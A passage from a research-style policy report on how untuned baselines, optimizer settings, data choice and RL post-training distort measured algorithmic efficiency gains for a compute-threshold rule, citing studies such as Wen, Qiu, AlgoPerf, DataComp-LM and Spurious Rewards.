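*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no shrinkage. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The team tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then used rules to adjust the settings for larger ones. The learning rate rule, maximal update parameterization, is meant to make each step change a layer's output by a similar amount however wide the layer is. The weight decay rule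 makes weight decay inversely proportional to the width. To check these rules, the team halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay on larger models, which never improved the results.

When the settings were left unchanged as the models grew, the gain quickly disappeared. Scaling Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW left a gain of less than 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's gain over the same tuned AdamW was therefore 1.4 or less than 1.1, depending on how its settings were scaled.

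This may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues gave Muon a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.004 or 0.008 at both 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Under Qiu's rule, the product of weight decay and learning rate should have fallen to a third, because the larger model is three times as wide. The product did fall for AdamW, because its best learning rate dropped from 0.008 to 0.002. Wen's team also tried twenty configurations for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters with the compute-optimal amount of data, but only two for Muon. Their study exposed weak AdamW baselines, but it may have used poor settings for Muon at the largest size.

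The two studies' results are a little closer than their headline figures suggest. Qiu and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen's figure of 1.1 comes from runs with eight times as much data. At 20 tokens per parameter, Wen's published losses imply a gain for Muon of nearly 1.2 at 1.2 billion parameters. That is still below the 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues found, and neither team tested models larger than 1.4 billion parameters. A regulator with a threshold of 1.25 could not determine from this evidence whether Muon meets it.

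### Why another benchmark ranked the optimizers differently

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a comparison of similar scope but ranked the optimizers differently. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. At 720 million parameters, MARS and AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, won by a clear margin. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, and in their tests MARS came behind Muon.

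Wen's team attributes most of the difference to batch size. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so an optimizer benefits more from averaging over more past gradients. In the experiments that Semenov's team tuned most heavily, batches held about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen's always held at least 400,000. Both teams probably chose batch sizes to suit their hardware. Semenov's team appears to have used one to eight GPUs for most runs, which makes small batches practical, while Wen's team had 128 of Google's TPU chips and needed large batches to use them fully.

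Batch size can't be the whole explanation, because Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens at 720 million parameters. Wen's team points to the learning rates in those runs, which were 0.001 to 0.002. These rates came from smaller models and were not retuned for some optimizers. Wen's own searches at 520 million parameters generally favored 0.004 to 0.008. Wen's team also tuned a separate learning rate for the parts of the model that Muon leaves to AdamW. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement, and they call it an initial investigation.

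Semenov's team showed how easily such choices can reverse a result. At 583 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW under settings from a popular public codebase. AdamW won after the team raised the weight decay to 0.1, removed an extra term from the loss, and let the learning rate fall to 1 percent of its peak instead of 10 percent.

They also found that the best weight decay depends on the length of the run, with 0.5 working better for short runs and 0.1 for long ones. The name "Muon" also covers two quite different optimizers. The original version applies no weight decay to the matrices inside the model, and a later version that does was much better at every size they tried. Anyone ruling on Muon would have to specify which version they meant.

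### One optimizer, two verdicts

Suppose a rule sets the gain threshold at 1.25, and a well-tuned AdamW recipe needs 10²¹ operations to reach the target loss. A new optimizer needs 9.1 × 10²⁰. Its gain is 1.10, so the rule permits it.

Now suppose the regulator has instead designated an AdamW recipe with a learning rate copied from an old paper, which needs 2 × 10²¹ operations to reach the same loss. The gain is now 2 × 10²¹ ÷ (9.1 × 10²⁰), or about 2.2, and the rule restricts the optimizer. In general,

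measured gain = gain over the tuned baseline × (C_untuned / C_tuned),

where both values of C are the compute needed to reach the same loss. An optimizer with a true gain of 1.10 crosses the threshold as soon as the last factor exceeds 1.25/1.10, or about 1.14.

A factor of two is the extreme case, which Wen and colleagues measured on a small model. Much smaller mistakes are enough to change the conclusion. The table uses their AdamW search at 520 million parameters. It converts loss into compute using a curve through their four tuned AdamW results at that size, extended slightly below the shortest run.

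| AdamW baseline at 520 million parameters | Final loss | Compute needed, relative to the tuned baseline | Measured gain of an optimizer with a true gain of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 3.110 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 3.135 | about 1.18 | about 1.30 |
| Warmup of 500 steps instead of 1,000 | 3.165 | about 1.40 | about 1.54 |
| Batches of 512 sequences instead of 256 | 3.169 | about 1.44 | about 1.58 |
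| Learning rate of 0.008 instead of 0.004 | 7.837 | training failed | no usable figure |

Each of the last four baselines differs from the tuned one by a factor of two in a single setting. Three of them would restrict the optimizer, and the other never reaches the target.

Even a careful regulator might choose two of these wrong values. Wen and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.008 worked best at 130 million and 300 million parameters with the compute-optimal amount of data. If the regulator tuned a small model thoroughly and published those values for use at 520 million parameters, its baseline would fail to train. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 0.002, and 0.008 failed again. A single list of values is therefore fair only near the model size used to tune it.

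### How AlgoPerf writes tuning into its rules

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, compares training algorithms under fixed rules for tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and language modeling. Each task fixes the model, dataset, hardware, target score and time limit, and entrants compete to reach the target soonest. On the language task, an algorithm must reduce perplexity, a measure derived from the validation loss, to 22.2995, and the basic time limit is just under nine hours.

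Entrants can choose between two sets of rules. Under external tuning, they submit one range of hyperparameter values for every task. The organizers draw several configurations from it and count the best run on each task. Under self-tuning, entrants submit either one configuration for all nine tasks or a program that adjusts its own settings, and any time the program spends searching counts toward its time. To compensate, self-tuning entrants get a longer time limit, which was three times the external-tuning limit in the first competition, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), and is now one and a half times.

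Which algorithm wins can depend on whether the rules allow a different configuration for each task. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW and scored them by how quickly they reached the targets, with some extrapolation for runs that fell short. With the best configuration for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51, a Muon-to-NAdamW ratio of 1.31. With a single configuration for all nine tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99, a ratio of 0.94. These scores measure time rather than compute, so they are not compute-equivalent gains. Still, a threshold of 1.25 would fall between the two ratios.

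The self-tuning results of 2026 also show how strong a tuned AdamW can be. Schedule-Free AdamW, a variant that doesn't need a planned decline in the learning rate, came first of thirteen entries. The second-placed entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but it phased in that method's extra average over 500,000 steps. The tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so in practice the entry was AdamW with good settings. An entry that really used AdEMAMix came twelfth, and the better of two Muon entries came sixth. A regulator that classified methods by the names in the code would have credited AdEMAMix with AdamW's result.

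The choice of targets affects results as much as tuning does. AlgoPerf gives no credit to an optimizer that narrowly misses a target, and Muon narrowly missed several. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12 percent easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first. But the same percentage change helps much more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10 percent easier, NAdamW needed only about 5 percent of its original time on a task that predicts clicks on advertisements, but about 75 percent on the language task. A regulator would do better to fix an exact loss for each model size than to ask whether a method comes "within 10 percent" of the baseline.

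AlgoPerf measures time, which would suit a legal test less well because better software improves a score even if the algorithm stays the same. The Muon entrants gained some of their points by dividing the optimizer's matrix calculations among the GPUs. A rule about training compute should count operations instead, including the optimizer's own, which Wen's and Qiu's teams both leave out.

### What the designation would have to contain

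The regulator would need to designate a tuning procedure along with the recipe, specifying which values to try, in what order or how many at random, and when to stop. It would also need a rule for setting hyperparameters at each model size and amount of data, such as Wen's fitted formulas or Qiu's scaling rules. This would not be prohibitively expensive at the sizes researchers have studied. Semenov's whole project took 30,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of sixteen GPUs could supply in about eleven weeks.

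Changing one hyperparameter at a time finds settings that no single change improves, but it can miss an improvement that requires two changes together, such as a higher learning rate with a lower weight decay. Random sampling can find such pairs, but with a fixed number of trials it penalizes methods that have more hyperparameters. AdEMAMix has seven in Kasimbeg's tests, and 85 percent of its sampled configurations scored very poorly. This is a reasonable penalty for being hard to use in a benchmark, but it would create a loophole under a gain threshold, because a complicated method would look weaker than it is and could stay below the threshold. Inspectors would need the right to continue the search when a result is just below the threshold.

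A fair comparison can't give both optimizers the same settings. Wen's team found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW. The best scaling rule also differs between optimizers, as Qiu's experiments with Muon showed. A company that wanted permission for Muon could propose using AdamW's scaling rule for both, which sounds fair but would bring the measured gain below 1.1. The regulator should require the best known rule for each optimizer.

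Including the tuning procedure in the baseline also settles how to treat gains from tuning. Correcting the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe saved up to half the compute without any new algorithm. If the baseline were a frozen list of values, that correction would count as a gain of up to twofold, and publishing it could be illegal. If the baseline includes a search, any setting the search would have found doesn't count as a gain, and ordinary engineering stays lawful. Better scaling rules, like the one that kept Muon's gain at 1.4 in Qiu's experiments, are harder to classify. Such a rule is a general discovery about training, but in a company's code it may look like a few changed numbers. The designation would have to specify whether new tuning rules count as methods.

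Even careful tuning leaves some error. If tuning can miss the best loss by an amount worth 7 percent of the data, as in Wen's longest runs, a measured gain between about 1.17 and 1.34 could reflect a true gain on either side of 1.25. The rule would need to specify whether to treat gains in that range as above or below 1.25.

### Whether AdamW is still a defensible default

AdamW is still the reference optimizer for most training of large language models, according to *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey from May (Ranganath, 2026). Wen and colleagues name one notable exception, Kimi K2, whose developers used MuonClip, a variant of the Muon optimizer. Muon first drew attention in the NanoGPT speed contest, and Qiu and colleagues cite its success with trillion-parameter models as a sign that it could replace AdamW.

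A large developer's switch to Muon is only weak evidence of a training gain, because Muon also saves memory. It stores one running average for most parameters where AdamW stores two, and Ranganath puts AdamW's two averages at about 8 gigabytes per billion parameters at standard precision. A company might switch to save memory even if models learned no faster with Muon.

AdamW has two advantages as a reference. Wen's team published its hyperparameter searches in detail, so a regulator could check its own baseline against theirs. AlgoPerf also shows that AdamW and its close relatives perform relatively well without tuning for each task.

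The main weakness of an AdamW baseline appears in small tests, the ones a regulator could most easily afford, where tuned Muon beats tuned AdamW by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. With a threshold of 1.25, the rule could restrict Muon itself based on a test at 130 million parameters, although Muon has been public since 2024. The baseline would also overstate the gains of methods built on Muon. A method that improves on Muon by a factor of 1.15 would measure about 1.27 over AdamW if Muon's own gain is 1.1, and 1.61 if it is 1.4. The rule would restrict the method in both cases, although its gain over public practice is well below the threshold.

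AdamW is therefore defensible as a reference for measuring gains, but not as the sole starting point for a legal limit. The regulator could tune AdamW and Muon separately at every test size and measure new methods against whichever needs less compute to reach the target. This would require a second set of hyperparameter searches, but it would also provide a comparison above 1.4 billion parameters with both optimizers properly tuned, which Wen's and Qiu's studies lack.

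## Experiments on architecture and training data

Wen's and Qiu's teams changed only the optimizer in the training recipe. Other researchers have run similar tests on the architecture and the training data. Untuned baselines distort the architecture results too. The data experiments have a new problem because models trained on different text have no common loss to compare.

### Old designs with better tuning

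Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested the LSTM against two newer designs that had outperformed it in published results. One was the recurrent highway network, and the other came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. They ran the same automatic tuner on all three.

On the Penn Treebank, a small, widely used text dataset, the best published perplexity was 65.4 for a highway network and 62.4 for the machine-designed network. The retuned LSTM reached 58.3 with fewer than half as many parameters as the machine-designed network. Tuning also improved the highway network, but only to 62.2. Melis and colleagues suspect that its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM, which is almost unavoidable when developing a new method.

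Tuning explained only part of the difference. An LSTM of the same size had scored 78.4 in 2014, and the 2017 version also had newer forms of dropout and used one table of word vectors for both input and output. Removing the shared table alone worsened the score by about 5 points. A regulator that designated "an LSTM" without these additions could have set a baseline 20 points too weak.

The best settings also depended on the data. With settings tuned on the Penn Treebank, a single-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size. Retuning on Wikitext-2 improved the score to 65.9 (lower is better). If a rule lets companies choose their own data, the regulator may therefore have to retune the baseline for each dataset. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials, which is practical at 24 million parameters but not at a billion.

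### Changes that fail in other people's code

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one Google codebase. They tested them on a 223-million-parameter model and kept the hyperparameters almost entirely fixed. Most changes did not meaningfully improve the model. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, such as a better activation function, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the same codebase.

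Implementation errors are an obvious possible explanation for the results. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The team tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer and cut its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. However, this is only one case out of more than 40.

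Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave improvements that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one of those failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The team also measured how much the baseline's average benchmark score varied with the random seed, and concluded that any improvement below about half a percentage point could be noise.

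Their results at 3 billion parameters look more encouraging. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the team trained the baseline only once at that size, and an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better than they are.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately trained every model with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0003. Wen's team found that 0.002 worked best at 1.2 billion parameters, so the Tencent baseline may be undertuned, although Wen's team used different data and batch sizes. Using identical settings shows whether a change improves an existing recipe without retuning, but a legal test should tune the settings separately for each change, as it should for each optimizer.

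The regulator would need to designate a particular version of the code as well as a written description. Otherwise a company could honestly measure a gain that an inspector working from the same description couldn't reproduce.

### Why loss can't compare recipes with different data

Some text is easier to predict than other text, so validation loss depends on the text as well as the recipe. A model trained on code might reach a loss of 1.5 on held-out code while a model trained on novels reaches 3.2 on held-out novels, and nobody could tell from these losses which recipe was better. The two kinds of text have different values of E, the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, so E no longer cancels in the formula for the gain.

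Testing both models on one fixed text is of limited help, because which model does better can depend on the text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) built 14 datasets by filtering the same web crawl in different ways, and evaluated models trained on them on collections of law, medicine, email and other text. They ranked the datasets by each constant in the fitted scaling laws. The rankings agreed only moderately between test texts, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46.

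The regulator can use validation loss, at least as a first test, when the baseline fixes the training data. If the baseline lets the data vary, the regulator needs to test what the finished model can do. It would calculate the gain in the same way as before, but by matching benchmark scores instead of losses.

Even with fixed data, a serious defect can raise the loss only slightly. Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax, the function that divides a model's attention among earlier words, with a simpler function. The loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but average benchmark accuracy fell by 16 points.

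### Seven years of recipes and datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 separated progress due to model recipes from progress due to training data. A "model recipe" here covers everything except the data. The experiment used one open recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web crawl. Pairing every recipe with every dataset gave 49 combinations.

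The researchers trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best split between model size and data. All models used the same tokenizer and context length. The researchers compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data (1.51-fold a year) and 3.7-fold for model recipes (1.24-fold a year), so a rule that ignored data would miss the larger part of the improvement. With a gain threshold of 1.25, ordinary public progress over a frozen baseline would reach the threshold in about six and a half months for data and just over a year for model recipes.

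The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. They fitted a simple model,

score = average + recipe effect + dataset effect,

to the grid at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and it explained 88 percent of the variance in scores. This sounds tidier than it is. The unexplained 12 percent means that a typical score differs from the prediction by about a third of the standard deviation across the grid (√0.12 ≈ 0.35). Some of this is noise, because the researchers trained each combination in the grid only once, whereas they used at least three seeds for the curves behind the gains.

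Measured in compute, the gains overlap heavily. Changing both recipe and data from 2019 to 2025 gave a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15 over the six years. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 predicts 44. For a fixed target score,

joint gain = data gain with the old recipe × recipe gain with the new data.

If the data gain with GPT-2's recipe is a factor of 12, the newer recipe adds only a factor of about 1.25 on modern data. As with the components of the Transformer, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total.

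The choice of benchmark affected the ranking too. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes medical papers, patents, court opinions and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers attribute this to how little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of legal or medical knowledge might well have reversed the result. GPT-NeoX's recipe also scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ operations, although it had a lower loss on the same held-out text.

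The largest budget is a thousandth of the 10²² at which the draft treaty's monitoring would begin. Testing at this small scale probably understates the value of newer recipes. Several of OLMo-2's changes keep large models stable, which matters little in a small run. Other improvements save memory when people use the model, so they don't appear as training gains. The researchers also tuned little besides the peak learning rate, and they acknowledge that the uncertainty in the recipe gains is wider than their error bars.

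Data gains might shrink in larger runs, because strict filtering leaves less text and a large model may have the capacity to learn from mediocre pages. OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, has only about 9 billion tokens. A run of 10¹⁹ operations at 20 tokens per parameter uses almost 6 billion, but a run ten times larger would need about 18 billion and would have to repeat the whole dataset. The experiment would then measure the dataset's size as much as its quality.

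The result also depends on which recipe and dataset represent each year. Choosing a different dataset for 2019 or 2025 could change the 12.0 figure considerably, and a regulator picking one official recipe a year would face the same problem.

### Holding the recipe fixed and changing the data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a public contest in which entrants may change only the training data. They filter a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text or mix in their own sources, then train a standard Transformer with fixed code and hyperparameters at one of five scales. The smallest model has 412 million parameters and takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and takes 1.1 × 10²² operations, just inside the treaty's monitored tier. That run needs about 7,300 H100-hours, or 19 days on a cluster of sixteen chips.

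The contest scores models on 53 tasks. Its main measure, CORE, is the average score on 22 of these tasks, which give steady results even for small models. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, is much less useful for small models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web dataset, scored 26.3 percent on MMLU, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

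Li and colleagues found that the best filter was a simple classifier that keeps the 10 percent of documents most similar to a set of good examples. CORE was 41.0 when the examples were instruction-style answers and popular Reddit explanations, but 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. In a company's code, switching to the better examples would look like a change of input file.

Their published scores allow a rough calculation of the gain from better data. The following models all have about 7 billion parameters, and DCLM-Baseline is the dataset Li's team built.

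| Training data | Tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

DCLM-Baseline beat FineWeb-Edu on both CORE and MMLU with half the compute, so its gain is more than 2 on each. Extrapolating FineWeb-Edu's scores linearly in the logarithm of compute puts the gain at about 3.2 on CORE and 2.1 on MMLU. Both datasets date from 2024 and were already well filtered, so large data gains don't vanish by 10²² operations.

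The table also suggests how precise a regulator's measurements would need to be. Doubling the compute raised DCLM-Baseline's CORE score by 4.8 points, so a gain of 1.25 corresponds to about 1.5 points. Li and colleagues were unable to explore how much scores vary between random seeds, and without that measurement nobody can say how reliably the test would detect such a gain.

A data method can help a weak baseline and harm a strong one. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources raised CORE by 2.2 points for C4, an older web dataset, and by 1.4 for the better-filtered RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.6 for the stronger DCLM-Baseline. If a rule used C4 as the reference, the regulator might restrict a practice that makes current data worse.

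### Whether small tests predict the best data

Li and colleagues found that small runs predicted the results of larger ones well. Across ten data methods, the correlation with scores at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.885 for scores at 412 million and 0.919 for scores at 1.4 billion. Even with correlations this high, two methods with similar scores could switch ranks at the larger scale.

Ardalani and colleagues reached a less convenient conclusion. They trained more than 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets, including the 14 filtered ones and nine containing text that a language model had rewritten. For each dataset they fitted

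L(N, D) = AN^(−α) + BD^(−β) + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Changing the data changed the exponents as well as the coefficients, and the curves for different datasets often crossed. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varied, by up to 182-fold at the budget of Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024. If that is even roughly right, a baseline with a fixed rule of 20 tokens per parameter would treat some datasets unfairly.

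Their numbers may be unreliable. Llama 3.1's budget is about 20,000 times that of the largest runs on filtered data, and the team used a learning rate of 0.0003 at every size. The fitted losses are also strangely high. For the dataset before deduplication (the removal of repeated documents), the published constants give a loss of about 10 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, compared with 11.8 for guessing at random from the tokenizer's 128,000 tokens.

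The paper's most striking claim, based on the same fits, is that removing exact duplicates reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100. It also reports that looser matching, which removes near-duplicates as well, saves a further factor of 10 over exact matching but only 300 in total. These figures can't all be right at a single loss, because 100 times 10 is 1,000. The crossing curves are a good reason to test data at more than one scale, but the specific factors are too doubtful to use for a legal threshold.

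### Open recipes that a regulator could designate

A public baseline needs public training data and code, which most "open" models lack. Companies often publish only a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outsiders can run such a model but can't retrain it, so they can't measure what one change to its recipe would do.

| Candidate | Design | What is public | Scale | Distance from current practice |
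|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | Dense | Data, filters, training code | Five sizes, 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² operations | 2024 recipe, weak on code and mathematics |
| OLMoE | Mixture of experts, 1.3 of 6.9 billion parameters active | Data, code, logs, checkpoints | About 4 × 10²² operations | 2024 recipe, very small |
| Olmo 3 | Dense | Data, code, logs, checkpoints | 7 and 32 billion parameters | More recent, but behind the frontier |
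| Marin 8B and 32B | Dense | Data, code, logs, failed experiments | 8 and 32 billion parameters | 2025 recipes |
| Marin's 2026 model | Mixture of experts, 16 of 129 billion parameters active | Marin's policy is to share everything | 10²³ operations | Closest in design to large current models |

Olmo 3 comes from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The released material includes the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that anyone with enough hardware could retrain the models from scratch. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts Olmo 3's main dataset at about six trillion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on one pass through that dataset would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the draft treaty would ban a run of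 that size. The regulator would have to use a smaller version, so it would need a rule for shrinking the recipe.

Marin is an open laboratory that began at Stanford and publishes its experiments as they happen, including its mistakes. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the 32-billion-parameter run going on most days. The run also showed that a recipe may not scale smoothly. Marin recounts in a retrospective that the loss jumped much more often after the team enlarged its 8-billion-parameter recipe.

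*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before the run finished, and then achieved a lower one. Public forecasts like this are especially useful to a regulator, which would often have to estimate the baseline's performance at sizes it couldn't afford to train, because they are a fair test of such estimates. If the regulator had used this forecast as its baseline, it would have slightly overstated every later gain.

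The choice between dense models and mixtures of experts may matter more than the choice between Olmo and Marin. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) activates 35 billion of its 1 trillion parameters at a time, or 3.5 percent. The share is 12 percent for Marin's 2026 model and 19 percent for OLMoE. Narang's team found in 2021 that mixtures of experts beat a dense Transformer at nearly equal numbers of operations, and *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, 2024) reports that its model trained about twice as fast as its dense counterpart. If the baseline were dense and the threshold were 1.25, the rule would restrict a design that developers have used openly for years.

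A dense baseline could also miss methods it should catch. Zhao and colleagues tested, in dense models, two ways of connecting layers whose inventors had reported benefits in very large mixture-of-experts models. Both made the dense models worse, although the team's version of one left out part of the original design. An inspector who tested only dense models would have concluded that neither method was an advance.

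As with AdamW and Muon, the regulator could keep both a dense baseline and a mixture-of-experts baseline and use whichever needs less compute. DataComp-LM can easily supply the dense baseline, since it already has five fixed scales. For the mixture-of-experts baseline, Marin's model is a better starting point than Olmo-core 3, the open training system Ai2 released in October 2026, because Olmo-core 3 is software rather than a recipe with measured performance. However, companies' secret datasets could make their own recipes much better than Marin's.

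## Post-training experiments and the choice of starting model

The training experiments so far concern pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) credits this stage with many of the most important abilities of current models, including long reasoning before an answer and work as agents. Reinforcement learning needed little compute at first. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on it for R1-Zero, which was 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

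A baseline that covers only pretraining would miss these gains. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested many models under uniform conditions. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 73.5 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 64.3 percent without reinforcement learning, although pretraining a model of that size on the same text takes nearly five times as much compute. The larger model stayed ahead on three of the six benchmarks. A regulator who compared only pretraining recipes would find no advance, because the small model's pretraining recipe hadn't changed.

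### How a training run works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs tasks whose answers a program can check. A typical run has six steps:

1. Engineers choose a starting model and a collection of problems with known answers. Khatri's team used about 53,000 mathematics problems.
2. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a batch. In most of Khatri's runs, a batch had 48 problems with 16 attempts at each.
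3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The algorithm converts each reward r into an advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where both statistics come from the attempts at the same problem.
5. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A rule called clipping limits how far one update can change the probability of any token.
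6. The updated model writes the next batch.

This version of the algorithm is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same problems can therefore be useful for one starting model and useless for another.

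Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, gave two starting models the same training. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8 to 71.0 on MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 32.5 to 38.6. Hochlehnert's results also show a large difference within the Qwen family. Three reinforcement-learning methods raised the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. Most methods gave no significant improvement on any benchmark when applied to a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. A regulator could therefore restrict or permit the same kind of method depending on which starting model was used.

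### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each of four increasingly bad replacements for the correct reward, keeping everything else the same. One rule rewarded the model's own most common answer, another rewarded any answer in the required box, a third rewarded particular wrong answers, and the last assigned rewards by coin flip. Wu, Wang and colleagues later ran similar tests on two other models.

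| What earned the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Shao) | Qwen2.5-7B (Wu, Wang) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Wu, Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| The model's most common answer | +27.1 | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| A wrong answer | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |

The figures are changes in MATH-500 score, in percentage points. The coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it made Llama worse. Shao's team found that OLMo2, Ai2's earlier open model, improved significantly only with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition newer than the models' training data, correct rewards clearly did better than the others even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

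If a regulator had measured gains against the untrained Qwen model, it would have counted rewarding answers by coin flip as a major advance. Shao and colleagues similarly warn in their revised abstract of February 2026 that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Competing explanations

Shao and colleagues think training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its solutions, though it could not run the code. It was right 61 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 95 percent. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 without any training.

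They suggest that clipping makes training on random rewards reinforce what the model already tends to do. If an update may multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its limit, since that would be 1.02, while a token at 0.05 reaches its limit at 0.06. Clipping therefore restricts increases in rare behavior more than increases in common behavior.

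Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling test problems from its pretraining data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored zero on a newer benchmark. The team then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by analyzing the model's layers to trace how training on spurious rewards switches it from reasoning to memorized answers.

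Memorization is a good reason not to test Qwen on MATH-500, but it may not explain every gain. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that random rewards also helped on a set of made-up operations with no sign of leaked problems. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 27.2 to 53.6, and Llama's from 60.4 to 69.2. They conclude that bad rewards work when the model is already capable of the task. But Llama may simply have learned how to present its answers, since rewarding the answer format alone raised its score by 8.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.8 from random rewards. Format accounts for much less of Qwen's gain.

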